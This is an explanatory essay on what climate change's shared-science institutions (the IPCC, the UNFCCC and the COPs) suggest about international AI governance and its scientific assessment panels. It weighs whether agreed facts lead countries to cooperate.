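# Lessons from climate change for governing AI: what shared scientific understanding can and cannot do for international cooperation

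## What is being compared, and what is claimed for shared science?

Climate change is the warming of the planet, caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Governments have shared a source of scientific advice on it, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), since 1988, and have had a treaty for negotiating what to do since 1992. Diplomats have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) for a much shorter time. Since 2023, governments have set up two international reviews of what researchers know about AI, and people who argue for such reviews often point to the IPCC as the model. They hope that countries will find it easier to act together if they start from the same facts. Experience with climate change since 1988 provides evidence on whether they do.

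### The climate institutions

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, set up the IPCC to give policymakers regular assessments of climate science, the effects of warming and the options for dealing with it. The panel, which has 195 member countries, reviews existing research from around the world but does not conduct research or monitor climate data itself. An IPCC fact sheet (2024) describes the assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", which means roughly that they can explain what a measure would achieve but leave the choice of measure to governments.

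The treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Boisson de Chazournes, in *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, traces it to scientists' warnings and calls the pace of the talks a record, with more than 140 states agreeing on a text in under seventeen months. Governments adopted it in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. It now has 198 parties, according to the secretariat's summary, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. They aim to keep greenhouse gases below the level at which human interference with the climate becomes "dangerous". Industrialised countries were to take the lead and bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000.

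Every year the parties meet at the Conference of the Parties (COP), the convention's highest decision-making body. The first COP met in Berlin in March 1995, as the UNFCCC's *Conference of the Parties (COP)* records, and the thirty-first in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. A COP decides by consensus, so a few determined parties can block a text that most would accept.

Two later agreements set numerical targets for the convention's aim. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community (now the European Union, EU). The targets averaged a five per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*. Developing countries had no such targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is legally binding and covers almost every country, but each country sets its own target. Its parties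 aim to hold warming "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. They submit national plans every five years, and each plan should go further than the last.

The UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* lists 194 parties as of 27 January 2026. The United States left that day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), and its exit from the UNFCCC itself is due in 2027. The Trump administration had also quit the IPCC earlier in January, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Leaving the science panel is unusual, and it matters here because the country with the largest historic emissions no longer takes part in the process that produces the common facts.

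### AI, the summits and the two assessments

General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of task, from writing and programming to analysing images. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, made them familiar to the public. The most capable of these systems at any given time are called frontier AI. Neither term covers the recommendation algorithms and facial recognition tools that were affecting people's lives before ChatGPT.

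Few organisations can build frontier AI systems. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the latest report of a long-running expert study, whose panel found frontier development concentrated among a small number of American and Chinese actors. The climate talks have no real parallel to this, because every country emits greenhouse gases, whereas most countries will only ever buy, use or be harmed by frontier AI that others have made.

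*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments began to look for common ground, and dates the Global Partnership on AI, a research body of 28 countries and the EU, to 2018. ChatGPT then made the matter urgent. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a review of the science on risks from advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the review and presented an interim version at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The full version was due before the French government's summit in February 2025. The review is now called the International AI Safety Report. It covers the risks of general-purpose AI, not its benefits. Independent experts write it, and governments can comment on it but cannot veto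 it.

The United Nations runs the other assessment. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel's first report, the *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven domains, including economics, security, human rights and child safety. It was timed to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN had scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. A fuller report should follow in time for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

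AI has no treaty like the UNFCCC, which nearly all countries have joined and under which they meet to bargain. Existing arrangements are looser. In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal means of enforcement. About 400 scientists from 34 countries responded in October that voluntary commitments are not enough. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story.

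The two histories run at different speeds, so entries that share a row did not happen at the same time.

| Climate | AI |
|---|---|
| 1988: two UN bodies set up the IPCC | 2018: Global Partnership on AI, as Pouget and colleagues date it |
| 1992: governments adopt the UNFCCC (in force 1994) | Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1995: first COP, in Berlin | November 2023: Bletchley summit; the UK commissions a scientific report |
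| 1997: Kyoto Protocol | May 2024: interim report at the Seoul summit |
| 2008–2012: Kyoto's targets apply | February 2025: AI Action Summit in France |
| 2015: Paris Agreement (in force 2016) | February 2026: UN General Assembly appoints the UN AI Panel |
| 27 January 2026: the US exit from Paris takes effect | July 2026: the panel's first report, then the Geneva dialogue |
| 2026: the United States begins to leave the UNFCCC and quits the IPCC | September 2026: six companies sign a voluntary White House accord |
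| November 2026: COP31 ends without an overarching agreement | October 2026: about 400 scientists call for an international body |

### Why agreeing on the facts is not agreeing on the bill

Ten households share a private lane full of potholes. Suppose that every £100 spent on repairs saves tyres and smooths journeys by an amount worth £300 in total, or £30 to each household. A household that pays £100 loses £70 on its own contribution, while each of its nine neighbours gains £30 without paying. If all ten pay £100, each gets £300 of benefit and ends up £200 better off. But a household that pays nothing while the other nine pay ends up £270 better off. Every household can work this out, and if they all act on it, no one pays and the potholes stay.

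This is a collective-action problem because everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each person gains by leaving the effort to others, which is called free riding. The repaired lane is roughly a public good, meaning that no resident can be kept off it and one driver's use doesn't leave less of it for others.

A stable climate has the same features on a much larger scale. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet wherever it comes from, so a country that avoids emitting it bears the cost but shares the benefit with the whole world. The lane makes the climate problem look easier than it is in two ways. Its households are all alike, whereas the United States alone accounts for nearly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide that countries have emitted since 1850, according to figures AP cites. Residents of a lane can also usually take a neighbour to court, but it is much harder to sue a sovereign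 state.

Now suppose the households hire a surveyor, who finds that the drain under the lane will collapse within two winters. All ten read the report and accept it, but they still haven't settled who pays. The report may well change some minds, since a collapsed drain costs more than a pothole, but someone can believe all of it and still hope that the neighbours will act.

The same gap separates scientific consensus, where experts agree on the facts, from political consensus, where governments agree on what to do, though people often call both simply "consensus". A shared knowledge base is a stage in between, when governments with different interests accept a set of findings as the starting point for negotiation. The IPCC is designed to reach this stage. As Pouget and colleagues explain, government representatives approve the summary of each report line by line.

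COP31 was a clear example of scientific consensus without political consensus. After the talks ended on 22 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there might be "no consensus in the negotiating room" but there was "no ambiguity in the science", according to Xinhua's *UN chief voices disappointment at COP31 outcome* (2026). The conference had rejected a general agreement, the "Antalya pact", in its final hours. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries turned it down, and that the text had no clear language on curbing fossil fuels or raising more climate finance. Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on money, including a proposed $120bn target for adapting to a warmer climate. These disputes partly support Guterres, since they were about what to cut and who pays. Delegates did adopt many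 smaller items, and around 80 countries signed up to an electrification target outside the formal talks.

Political agreement can also come before the science is settled. The UNFCCC secretariat points out that governments had far less evidence in the early 1990s than they have now. They bound themselves to act despite scientific uncertainty, using wording from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer.

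Neither consensus is far along in AI. The study that Smith summarises found little agreement among states on the direction of AI governance. On the science, Bengio said at the launch of the UN panel's report that AI capabilities are "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

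### Necessary, helpful or enough

People who want shared science on AI make claims that differ in strength, sometimes on a single page. They may claim that cooperation requires shared understanding, that shared understanding makes cooperation come sooner or go further, or that cooperation will follow once countries agree on the facts.

Pouget and colleagues make the first claim, writing that shared scientific understanding has been "a necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks. Their summary more mildly calls it "an important first step toward collective action", which leaves room for other first steps. Guterres stated the strong version as a slogan in July 2026: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand."

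A single case of successful cooperation without shared understanding would refute this claim, and the 1992 convention comes close to being one. By then, though, the IPCC had existed for four years and scientists had persuaded governments that there was a problem, even though its size and timing were still open. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how much understanding it requires. It is plausible if governments need only agree that a danger exists. If it requires settled evidence, the convention counts against it, and it also conflicts with what the UN panel calls its central evidence challenge, the "evidence dilemma": by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Guterres himself told governments "Do not wait" on the day the report came out, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), although his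 slogan, taken literally, would give them a reason to wait.

The middle claim has the most defenders. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites the IPCC as a strong example under the heading "Scientific consensus has power". It argues that meetings of scientists can succeed where politicians get stuck because scientists are more comfortable admitting uncertainty and having others criticize their work. Microsoft lists building scientific consensus as one of four functions of international AI governance, along with managing global risks, setting standards and widening access to resources, and it also uses the IPCC as the model. Chatham House adds that the benefit depends on how findings reach policymakers, who can co-opt independent experts, reframe their work or blame them.

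The claim that shared science helps international cooperation is plausible but hard to test. A failed summit doesn't refute it, because the summit might have gone worse without the science. To make the claim useful, its defenders need to explain how scientific findings change what governments do, and roughly how much.

Hardly anyone defends the third claim outright. Pouget and colleagues reject it, writing that shared understanding "does not guarantee international cooperation". Guterres came close to making it when he said of the UN panel's report that "We can no longer say we did not know", but in his next sentence he left it to everyone else to decide what to do with the knowledge. The claim is still worth listing because people can easily assume it without defending it. For example, a government that has helped to found a scientific panel can present the panel as its response to the problem.

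The climate record is already enough to reject the claim that shared science by itself produces adequate action. On 11 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told leaders in Antalya, "We know the truth. Now we must act on it" (UNFCCC, *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, 2026). He also said that global emissions need to fall by about 6 per cent a year and that current national plans would deliver a third of that at best. Emissions in 2025, thirty-seven years after the IPCC was founded, were the highest ever.

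## How does the IPCC turn research into findings that governments accept?

The IPCC publishes a full assessment of climate change every five to seven years. Three groups of scientists each write a report. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines the main findings. The latest complete assessment, the sixth, came out between 2021 and 2023. Its Working Group I report took about four years, from a planning meeting in 2017 to August 2021, when governments approved the text.

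### From outline to approved summary

Governments take part from the beginning. In May 2017 experts met in Addis Ababa to sketch the chapters of the three reports, a step the IPCC calls scoping, and in September government delegates approved the outlines. Delegates therefore help decide which questions the authors must cover before the writing starts. Some also use this stage to influence the wording. Delegates settled the outlines for the seventh assessment in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. Afterwards, the IPCC vice-chair Diána Ürge-Vorsatz complained that some delegates had replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in the working documents, as Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) records.

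Governments and observer organisations then nominate scientists. For the sixth assessment, they nominated 2,858. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect to run the assessment, chose 721 of them, considering expertise as well as the mix of regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. The Working Group I report had 234 authors. The IPCC doesn't pay its authors. They read published research, more than 14,000 papers for this report, and judge what the research as a whole shows.

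Authors write several drafts, which outsiders review in three rounds. Experts comment first, then experts and governments together, then governments alone (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as an expert reviewer, including people who doubt the whole enterprise. The Working Group I report drew 78,007 comments, about 23,000 of them on the first draft and 51,000 on the second. The three working group reports together drew nearly 200,000. Authors must answer each comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes both. Other scientists, called review editors, check that the authors have dealt with the objections.

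Delegates and authors then meet for a week or two (online in 2021, because of the pandemic) to go through the Summary for Policymakers one sentence at a time, with the text on a screen. Any delegation can object or propose other words. The authors say whether the underlying chapter supports the change, and if it doesn't, they can refuse it. When delegates can't agree on a sentence, a smaller group works on it separately. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without debating each line.

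A delegation can therefore change the emphasis, ask for a caveat or hold out until a sentence is removed, even if the sentence is true, but it can't add a claim that the evidence contradicts, because the authors can keep it out.

Governments bargained over the sixth assessment's synthesis report at the meeting that approved it, which was held in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023 and ran two days over. Quartz, relying on reporters inside the room, describes Saudi Arabia resisting a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Norway softening language on emission cuts. China tried to remove the finding that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to hold warming to 1.5°C, though it accepted the same numbers in a chart.

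Governments benefit from this effort. Once they have adopted a summary, its findings count as facts that all of them recognise, according to the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026). A government that approved a sentence in March will find it awkward to dispute it at a COP in November.

### What "very likely" means

IPCC authors must agree on a text with 195 governments, so they need words that mean the same thing to everyone. They use two scales, which they have refined over several assessments.

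IPCC authors use judgement to assign a confidence level to a finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and its agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. They also express likelihood as a probability, but only when they have enough evidence to quantify their uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90, "extremely likely" at least 95 and "virtually certain" at least 99.

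These terms are easy to misread. In 2021 Working Group I estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by an amount likely between 2.5 and 4°C, and very likely between 2 and 5°C. A reader may take the "likely" range as the limits of what can happen, but there is up to one chance in three that the true figure lies outside it, and up to one in ten that it lies outside the wider range. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, even with the definitions at hand. Printing the numbers next to the words helped readers interpret the terms as intended.

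The finding on the human cause of warming shows how the wording has moved as the evidence grew.

| Year | The IPCC's conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far fits the models, but could also be natural | None given |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" human influence | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | 66–90%, as the panel then defined "likely" |
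| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause since the mid-20th century | At least 95% |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the air, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

The IPCC's 1995 finding of a "discernible" human influence on climate got its adjective after a long argument in Madrid. The draft summary said "appreciable", but delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed the sentence, and the meeting settled on "discernible". Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter supporting the finding, then revised that chapter, and critics accused him of tampering with an approved text. He and the panel's leaders replied that he had responded to review comments and followed the rules. The episode was an early sign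 that a procedure involving both scientists and governments exposes the scientists to outside attack.

Confidence rose after that mainly because the warming continued and scientists got better at separating its causes. Climate models reproduced the warming of recent decades when they included greenhouse gases, but not when they included only natural influences such as the sun and volcanoes.

The statements in the table differ in content as well as certainty. In 2013 the panel said humans were the *dominant* cause of warming. Its 2021 statement that it is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet is a weaker claim, held with complete certainty. The panel estimated the size of the effect separately. Its best estimate is that humans caused 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. The observed warming over that time was 1.06°C,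 so the best estimate is that humans caused practically all of it.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

In 2007 Working Group II claimed in its chapter on Asia that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciologists knew this was close to impossible, because glaciers hundreds of metres thick do not melt in a few decades. The working group had taken the date from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article. Nobody had published it in a scientific journal.

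Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors didn't fix it. When an Indian government discussion paper disputed the alarm about the glaciers in late 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC's leaders admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not applied the panel's standards.

The claim never appeared in the Summary for Policymakers, which governments had gone through line by line. It was in a chapter of a volume of more than 900 pages. Its absence from the summary doesn't show that approval works, because delegates never had to vote on the claim and didn't catch the error. Expert review is the safeguard against this kind of mistake. In this case reviewers raised the alarm, but the authors left the claim in.

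The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an umbrella body of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the assessments had succeeded overall, but that the panel's management had not kept up with their size and political weight. It recommended an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy, a stronger role for review editors, and clear labels on sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also criticised Working Group II for attaching "high confidence" to statements too vague to test. Over the next two years, the IPCC adopted much of what the committee recommended, including a procedure for correcting errors and tighter guidance on the uncertainty terms.

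### Do governments weaken the findings?

In a 2016 paper, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final texts to look for evidence that line-by-line approval waters down the science, as many people assume. They found that the summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent reports. In one summary that they followed from start to finish, its authors made most of the changes before the approval meeting, in response to written comments, and those changes mostly made the text clearer and more rigorous. Delegates at the meeting tended to ask for policy relevance and more examples.

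But the same study found that politically sensitive passages shrank when governments could not agree on them. The best-known case is the Working Group III summary of 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject, keeping only sentences that made no government uncomfortable. He suggested renaming the document a summary *by* policymakers. Delegates at the same meeting also removed charts that sorted countries' emissions by income group.

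All the deleted material stayed in the full report, which anyone can read, but without governments' endorsement. Government approval seems to do little harm to findings about the physical climate. It does real harm to findings about particular countries, which are often the ones negotiators would need to divide up the work.

Another complaint is that scientists themselves understate the danger in IPCC reports. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed comparisons of earlier projections with what later happened. They found that scientists, particularly in Working Group I, had underestimated some key changes more often than they had overestimated them. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it comes from a professional culture that values restraint and detachment, in which dramatic results feel less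 scientific and so scientists demand more evidence for them. Sea-level rise was one of the changes underestimated. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated that the sea had risen about 60 per cent faster since 1993 than in the IPCC's central projection.

The same comparison found that global temperature had followed the projections closely over those years, so the bias, if there is one, does not affect everything. Brysse and colleagues noted that overestimates also occur, and the 2035 date is an extreme example. Later IPCC authors have corrected in both directions. In 2021 Working Group I judged that some of the newest climate models warmed too fast, and gave a lower estimate than those models would have produced. It also warned that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, although it thought this unlikely. The IPCC's numerical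 range in 2007 had left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because nobody could model them well.

This last change addresses most of the valid part of the complaint. A range that most experts can accept gives a government little information about the unlikely disaster it might want to insure against, so authors have to describe that disaster separately. If Brysse and colleagues are right about the cause, taking governments out of the process would not have produced those descriptions.

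### A seventh assessment without a publication date

Governments control the procedure, so they can also stall it. Since January 2024 they have argued about when the three reports of the seventh assessment (AR7) should appear. In October 2026 they met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree for the sixth time in a row. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting on its last evening and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session.

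The quarrel is about the global stocktake, a review every five years of countries' progress towards the goals of the Paris Agreement. Its results are supposed to guide their next national targets. The second stocktake ends at COP33 in November 2028. Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the possible schedules to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them in an account for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, that leans towards the later dates.

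| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The European Union, small island states, the least developed countries and much of Latin America want all three reports before COP33. They argue that an assessment published after the stocktake can't inform it, and that the next stocktake is five years later. Climate Analytics (2025), a research group that favours the earlier dates, points out that governments had already asked the IPCC, in the text of the first stocktake, to consider having its reports ready for the second. One expert told Carbon Brief that missing the stocktake would be a "major historical break".

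Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus preferred 2029 for the second and third reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. They argued that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years under the fast schedules, that reviews would overlap, and that ministries with few climate specialists would struggle to read everything. India said it worried about whether scientists from developing countries could take part meaningfully, and it argued that the IPCC serves more purposes than one treaty's calendar. Kenya, with China's backing, also asked for more time and for more money to help those scientists, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*.

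The concern about participation has a basis in fact. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that when the Hangzhou meeting ran over by more than 30 hours, many small delegations had to leave, and the remaining governments made the final decisions without them. Delegates from poorer countries also had to leave the Addis Ababa meeting to catch flights home. But these countries often want the reports early. The least developed countries protested at the delay, and Zambia proposed reviews that don't overlap and more support for developing countries, so that the reports could come early and these countries could still take part. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Raman Sukumar, an Indian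 ecologist who is vice-chair of Working Group II, disagreed with his government and said an adaptation report before COP33 would be in the interest of the global South.

Some people inside the IPCC doubt that governments are giving their real reasons. Bart van den Hurk, who co-chairs Working Group II, suspects that governments are slowing the process on purpose, as Nieuws.nl's *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027* reports. The suspicion is understandable because several of the countries asking for 2029 export oil and gas and would face pressure from a new report on emission cuts. But motives are hard to prove, and a government with a selfish reason for delay can still have a sound argument for it.

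Both sides may also be exaggerating the stakes. The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and under all four options only the physical science report would be out by then. Under the fast schedules, negotiators would get the emissions report one or two months before the summit. The slow schedule would give authors and reviewers only nine or ten months more than the first option would.

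A funding shortfall made the deadlock worse. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and in 2025 its trust fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs while governments and organisations paid in 3.8 million, according to an IPCC fundraising paper (2026). The United States, once the biggest funder at about $1.7 million a year, now gives nothing, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. In the spring Skea said he had no "existential angst" about the finances, as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. By October he was warning that the assessment might not be finished with contributions at their current level, and that they would have to rise above 5.8 million francs a year unless the panel cut its spending sharply.

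The sums are tiny for governments, and a few rich countries could cover them. But India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing the budget until the panel had settled the schedule, so the two disputes blocked each other. This worked against the later-date camp's top priority, because most of the fund pays for people from developing and transition countries to attend meetings. A proposal to pay for two delegates from each developing country instead of one also failed. The secretariat estimated that the second delegate could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*.

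The session resumed online on 1 December and ended early on 4 December with a budget for 2027 but no schedule. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments put off the schedule until their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. Skea called the outcome encouraging. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's press release was "misleading" and that the work could go on, but "under very difficult conditions".

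The postponement helps the countries that wanted the reports in 2029. Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, those countries have probably got the later date without persuading the others, because decisions require consensus and they only had to keep refusing. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors have promised in an open letter to keep writing promptly anyway. They can finish their drafts without a schedule, but governments have to approve the summaries.

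## What did agreed climate science change in policy?

Governments argued for three years over the dates of the next IPCC reports, so they presumably think the reports make a difference. Political scientists have two main explanations of how an expert assessment can influence governments. Five IPCC reports and the decisions that followed each one provide a test of both.

### How experts can change what governments want

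The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) observed in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on knowledge and power, that governments facing a technical problem often don't know what their own interests are. A trade ministry can work out by itself how a tariff will affect the country's steelmakers, but in the 1980s no ministry could do the same for the effect of doubled carbon dioxide on the country's harvests.

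Haas argued that this kind of uncertainty makes officials look for advice. They need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and what would probably follow from interfering with it. Raw data and guesses about other countries' intentions won't help them much. The people who can give these explanations may form what Haas called an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

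Such experts may tell officials directly what their country's interests are, or point out a feature of the problem that lets officials work those interests out themselves. Officials they persuade then try to persuade other governments. Some of the experts also gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats. The institutions they help build can keep countries cooperating after the balance of power that first made cooperation possible has shifted.

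Haas wrote that the distribution of power between countries strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice. One of his contributors, John Ikenberry, studied British and American economic planning after the Second World War and found that experts could reach agreement only on matters away from the main political fights.

Climate scientists fitted Haas's definition of an epistemic community best before the IPCC existed. In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that greenhouse gases were likely to be the most important cause of climate change over the next century. They also recommended that governments and researchers promote a climate programme, so they shared both a belief about causes and a policy aim. IPCC authors share causal beliefs and standards of evidence, but they are supposed to leave policy aims to governments.

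The other explanation is that an assessment's influence depends on its audience. *Global environmental assessments* (edited by Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson, 2006) compared assessments of several environmental problems and traced their influence to three qualities. An assessment is salient if it bears on a decision the user has to make, credible if the user trusts the science, and legitimate if the user thinks the process was fair and took people like them into account.

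*Information as Influence*, a working paper by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues from the same project, explained that each audience judges these qualities for itself. The same report can therefore be credible in Oslo and suspect in Riyadh. An institution can also gain one quality at the expense of another. Governments trust the IPCC's summaries more because they help to edit them, but critics used the 1995 editing to attack the science.

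### Five reports and what came after them

| IPCC report | What came next | What negotiators took from the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, first assessment | UNFCCC, 1992 | The cause of the problem, and the aim of stabilising concentrations |
| 1995, second assessment | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Exchange rates between greenhouse gases |
| 2007, fourth assessment | Copenhagen summit, 2009 | A range of cuts for industrialised countries |
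| 2013–14, fifth assessment | Paris Agreement, 2015 | The logic of a carbon budget |
| 2018, special report on 1.5°C | National net-zero targets, mostly from 2019 | A date |

In 1990 the IPCC concluded that human activity was substantially raising greenhouse gas concentrations. It calculated that emissions of carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases would have to fall immediately by more than 60 per cent to hold concentrations steady. The UNFCCC's objective uses the same concept, committing the parties to stabilise concentrations but not specifying a level. According to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the convention reflects the 1990 findings "to a large extent".

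However, some of the "findings" the Court lists are judgements about fairness rather than science, including that industrialised and developing countries have a "common but varied responsibility" for the problem and that industrialised countries should take the lead. These came from the IPCC's work on response strategies, in which government officials played a large part. When diplomats wrote similar principles into the treaty, they were therefore drawing partly on the work of other government officials.

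The IPCC finished the 1990 report in time for the Second World Climate Conference, which met in Geneva that autumn. First, 747 scientists and technology experts agreed that strong measures were now needed despite the remaining uncertainties. Ministers and heads of government from 137 states and the European Community then bargained hard but set no targets, according to the UNFCCC's *The Second World Climate Conference*. The Community had already proposed a target of bringing carbon dioxide emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000.

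The ministers accepted that they should act without waiting for certainty, and they called for a treaty by June 1992. The IPCC updated its report that year for the treaty talks. The convention included the Community's proposal only as a loosely worded aim for industrialised countries, because the United States under George H. W. Bush refused a binding target. The IPCC's first report helped persuade governments that they needed a treaty, but the treaty's strength depended on what the United States would sign.

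In April 1995, governments agreed on the Berlin Mandate, the decision to negotiate binding targets. The IPCC approved its second assessment's finding of a "discernible" human influence on climate in Madrid in late November. The report therefore could not have started the Kyoto talks, though it often gets credit for doing so. Climate Policy Info Hub, a European website, calls the finding an important reason for the Berlin Mandate, and SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency, writes that the report "led to the negotiation" of the protocol. Jared Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, an essay on AI summits, writes that governments in Berlin rejected their earlier efforts as inadequate and began work on binding targets years before a strong consensus existed.

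The report did matter later in the talks. At the second COP, in Geneva in July 1996, the American delegation cited it when announcing that the United States would accept binding targets. But countries settled the size of those targets by bargaining, and nothing in the report explains why they differed. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 and Japan 6, while Australia won the right to increase its emissions by 8 per cent.

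Negotiators took their method of adding up different gases straight from the IPCC. The panel had estimated that a tonne of methane would trap about 21 times as much heat over a hundred years as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so under Kyoto, cutting a tonne of methane counted as cutting 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide towards a country's target. The choice of a hundred years was political. The IPCC's figure over twenty years was 56, which would have given far more weight to methane from cows and leaking gas pipes.

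A chapter of the IPCC's 2007 Working Group III report compared studies on how countries could share the effort of keeping greenhouse gas concentrations low. In those studies, industrialised countries as a group had to cut emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. At the Bali COP that December, the European Union wanted this range in the mandate for the next round of talks, and the United States did not. They compromised on a footnote citing page numbers in the IPCC report.

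The cuts that industrialised countries offered at Copenhagen two years later added up to less than 25 per cent. The American offer was about 4 per cent, as much as the White House thought it could get through Congress. The salience, credibility and legitimacy account does not easily explain this. The range bore directly on the decision, most governments trusted it, and they had set up the process that produced it, but it did not change the offers. It did give everyone a standard for judging them. In Durban in 2011 the parties noted "with grave concern" the gap between their own pledges and the emissions paths that would hold warming to 2°C or 1.5°C.

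Governments also credited the IPCC with the 2°C limit on warming, although it had described what would happen at different temperatures and had never recommended a limit. The Copenhagen Accord recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, and the following year the Cancún Agreements cited the IPCC's 2007 report in support of that limit. European environment ministers had already adopted it in 1996. How much damage is too much is a value judgement, which politicians may find easier to defend if they can attribute it to scientists.

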